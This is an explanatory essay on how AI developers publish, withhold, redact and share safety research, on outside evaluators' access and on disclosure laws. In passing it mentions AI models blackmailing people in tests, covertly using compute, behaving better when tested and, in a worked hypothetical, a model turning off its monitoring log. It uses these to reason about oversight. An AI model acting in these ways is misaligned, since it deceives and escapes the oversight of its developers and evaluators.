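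A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy. In November 2023, 90 days after alerting OpenAI, DeepMind researchers and several university colleagues published a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. This shows that DeepMind was willing to publish such work in 2023, but it doesn't rule out that managers blocked another paper later, under stricter rules.

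If the employee's account is right, DeepMind was worried about its relations with a competitor, not about misuse or losing a lead. The harm would depend on whether DeepMind warned OpenAI privately, and neither company has disclosed this. A private warning could have protected ChatGPT's users, but it would not have alerted other developers whose models had the same weakness.

### Why a company might keep safety work internal

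*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several commercial motives for keeping safety research secret. Business customers want reliable models, so a company may not want competitors to copy the techniques that make its own reliable. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes it both safer and more useful. A company that expects stricter laws could also gain by being first to know how to comply.

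One reader of the essay objected that this should not apply to research on catastrophes, because a customer bears only a tiny part of the risk of human extinction and has little reason to choose a supplier that reduces it. A company would therefore gain nothing by keeping such research from competitors. The author replied that preventing catastrophes is hard to separate from everyday safety. A model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes would be both an early sign of catastrophic risk and an expense that any customer would want to avoid. The commercial motive for secrecy is therefore probably strongest for techniques that also solve everyday problems.

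A company may also keep quiet to protect its reputation. Describing a danger it can't fix may make it look careless, and publishing a safety technique that is too expensive to use may lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. Another reader recalled that when Anthropic reported tests in which Claude blackmailed people, many news articles attacked Claude, although other companies' models might have done the same. A company that sees a competitor criticised for its openness may decide to run fewer such tests or keep the results internal.

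Most unpublished work likely has a mundane explanation, according to the essay. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model, and small engineering improvements may not seem original enough to publish.

Withholding research is sometimes defensible. Full instructions for bypassing a commercially available model's safeguards would help criminals immediately. A preliminary result that looks alarming may deserve a few weeks of checking before publication. Some safety research would also help competitors build more capable models. A weaker argument for secrecy is that future models might learn bad behaviour by being trained on papers about it, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner does not think people should stop sharing their concerns, and developers can try to filter such papers out of the training data.

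### Who publishes safety research, and on what

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of these and the universities to 795.

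Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had many more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Counting papers therefore understates what other researchers would lose if one of these companies stopped publishing.

The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and published much less on what happens once people use the models. The table shows how many papers mention certain subjects in the title or abstract. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each.

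| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 | 53 | 13% |

The companies' share was highest for errors, which annoy paying customers, and lowest for misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits a commercial explanation, but the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, although every large developer uses such systems.

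Strauss and colleagues counted only published work, so they could not tell whether the companies had withheld research on these subjects or never done it. They also left out system cards. They found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

Universities can't easily fill the gaps, because the companies hold the usage records, failure reports and internal test results. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to withhold this data, since a record of biased or manipulative answers could be used against them in court. The researchers propose giving academics limited samples and accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, with some legal protection for companies that share.

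### Levels of access to a model

An outsider's access determines which safety questions the outsider can answer.

| Access | What an outsider can study |
|---|---|
| Public product | How the model and its safeguards respond to ordinary users |
| Programming interface | Thousands of automated tests, often without the product's own safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | The model's internal workings, and how it changes with further training |
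| Early access before release | Dangerous abilities, while the company can still change its plans |
| Confidential documents and interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions |
| Employee-like access | Training, internal deployment, monitoring and the decisions behind them |

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, but they often have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025. A week is enough to run a prepared set of tests but leaves little time to follow up a strange result.

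Testing the finished model also misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The risk depends on how the company monitors the model, too. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from more of this work, but an unreleased model carried out the attack, which supports Apollo's argument.

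Confidential documents can reveal some of what tests miss. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using its own tests, unredacted company documents, written answers and staff interviews. Anthropic still chose most of the documents, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access can look for evidence that nobody thought to hand over.

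Irene Solaiman, who devised a scale of model releases and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test result may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Outside evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them may train its next model on them, deliberately or not, which would make the test useless. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which outsiders test a model while keeping their questions encrypted or otherwise hidden. Three researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the questions also makes it easier to test for abilities where the questions themselves are dangerous, such as designing a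 virus.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Access helps the public only if evaluators can report what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. Reuters reported on 13 October that, until at least 5 October, both companies had wanted strict control over publication. Its two sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. According to Stan's summary, the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

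Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. Anthropic could therefore have a lot removed by interpreting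 a category such as "training information" broadly.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four assessors, each with a limited subject: Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

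Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to undermine their own safety controls during training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

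| Arrangement | What the company can remove | Other control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | A week's notice but no right of approval; any company could withdraw |
| New evaluation firms at Anthropic | Anthropic reviews the whole report | Anthropic signs off the report |
| METR's staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | No veto |
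| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw before publication if they disliked the findings, which was potentially as powerful as a veto. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so passages without a note may also have been incomplete.

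Sam Altman had promised employee-level access on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed it because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This protection is valuable because readers can then tell whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look for one.

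Nobody has settled how to pay for this work. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in such evaluation. An evaluator that depends on a company's money may be reluctant to publish something that would end the relationship, even if the contract allows it.

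### Redactions in METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows the value and limits of deep access. METR saw internal figures on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In November it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though this estimate was very uncertain.

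According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October for METR's embedded staff.

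METR's access also showed that Anthropic had given a misleading impression of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up the work "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

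Readers still have to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) had warned of this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because accounting has settled rules. Nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a model might escape human control, and experts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can work out what the rules should be.

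### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment that explains how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

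Much of the information SB 53 requires goes only to the state, including summaries of risks from internal use. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public will get only anonymised summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027. The law also protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

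New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version resembles California's law but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers and publish an annual report.

The EU AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training. For the most powerful models, developers must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Several frontier developers signed a voluntary code under which they send the office a detailed safety report on each such model, but publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers that break the Act's rules on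 general-purpose models. It is much less clear how far those rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

None of the three laws requires a company to publish research papers, explain its training methods or let outside scientists study a model. A company could therefore comply with all three and still stop publishing safety research. The laws mainly make it harder to release a powerful model without saying anything about its dangers.

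### Sharing among companies

Companies can also tell each other about dangers without telling the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". Their concerns include models that act autonomously.

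According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement does not mention sharing techniques for making models safer, so one company might warn the others about a problem and keep the solution to itself. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether it is binding or how often companies use it. One reader of the essay observed that some industry bodies are powerful and others are little more than publicity, and that the forum's existence alone does not show which kind it is.

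Safety ideas also spread informally. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to travel between companies through personal contacts. This helps researchers who live near each other in California much more than those in China or at most universities.

### Following one flaw

Suppose a company is training an unreleased model. In about one of every 2,000 long programming tasks, the model turns off the log that its monitoring software reads. Staff notice this while reviewing the records of 20,000 tasks, which contain about ten examples. They change the training, and the behaviour disappears from their tests. Nobody knows whether the model has stopped or has learned to do it less visibly.

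An outside tester who gets the model for a week and runs 200 long tasks would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the original behaviour at least once (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). After the change in training, the tester would probably not see it. Whether anyone else learns of the flaw depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who would learn of the flaw |
|---|---|
| No outside access | Only the company's staff, unless it chooses to publish |
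| A week of testing before release | Probably nobody |
| Review of confidential documents | The evaluator, if the documents mention it |
| METR's terms at Anthropic | METR's staff, if they find it, and then the public in outline |
| OpenAI's terms | Any assessor whose subject covers it, and then the public, perhaps after a delay |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members, if the company reports it as a vulnerability |
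| SB 53 | California's emergency office within 15 days, if it counts as a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's new office within 72 hours, if it counts as a safety incident |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody while the model is internal; the AI Office might read about it after release |

The legal reports depend on the company's judgment. The company could argue that the model turned off the log to save time, not to deceive anyone, or that the flaw did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. An embedded evaluator could dispute this, but a regulator that receives no report would not know to challenge it.

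Other developers would most want to know which part of the training caused the behaviour and what the company changed to remove it. The company would be most likely to redact these details, because they reveal how it trains its models. Competitors might therefore learn from a public report that the problem exists, but not how to find or fix it in their own models.

### Does secrecy slow dangerous progress?

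The best argument for withholding some safety research is that the research can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but the technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for larger models. Research on supervising models that are smarter than their supervisors could have a similar effect, because better supervision also makes training more effective.

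Anthropic's redactions rest on the same reasoning. If METR had published exactly which uses of AI speed up research most, competitors could have copied them. But secrecy probably delays competitors by only months, because staff leave and other developers make the same discoveries independently. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger.

*On closed-door AI safety research* mentions another possible benefit of secrecy. If companies can't copy each other's safety work, each has to build its own safety team. That leaves it with fewer people to make models more capable, and may give it a deeper understanding of the methods it uses. This works only if a company would rather pay for the research than go without it. A careless company might release a less safe model instead.

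Duplicated research can take up a lot of researchers' time. If five companies each need ten researcher-years to develop a way of detecting hidden reasoning, working separately takes 50 researcher-years in total. If one company publishes its method and the other four each need two researcher-years to adapt it, the total falls to 18, which frees 32 for other safety problems. Some duplication is useful because a second team may discover that the first was wrong, but the teams have to see each other's results to find this out.

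Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. If a company's reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of noticing an error in a safety test, they will miss it 40 per cent of the time. If three outside groups also examine the test, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the error, the chance that everyone misses it falls to about 14 per cent (0.4 × 0.7³). The improvement would be smaller if the outsiders shared the company's assumptions, but they are also less likely to want a particular answer.

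Makers of self-driving cars are reluctant to share crash data, which is a warning for AI. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, summarised in the same essay, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One complained that many companies' cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The study recommends that companies share what is essential for safety but be allowed to keep the details of their designs private.

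AI companies could make a similar division. The case for publishing is much stronger than the case for secrecy when research describes how a model misbehaved, a safety technique that failed or a flaw in a widely used test. Such research gives competitors little help in building a stronger model, and hiding it leaves them likely to repeat the same mistakes. A detailed training method can reasonably stay private for a time, provided that outside evaluators can examine its risks.

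The division is hardest to make for evidence about how quickly AI is improving itself. Competitors could use it, but governments and the public need it to decide whether AI development should slow down. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. This would give elected officials more than METR's conclusions while keeping the details from competitors. Outside scientists still could not check the conclusions.
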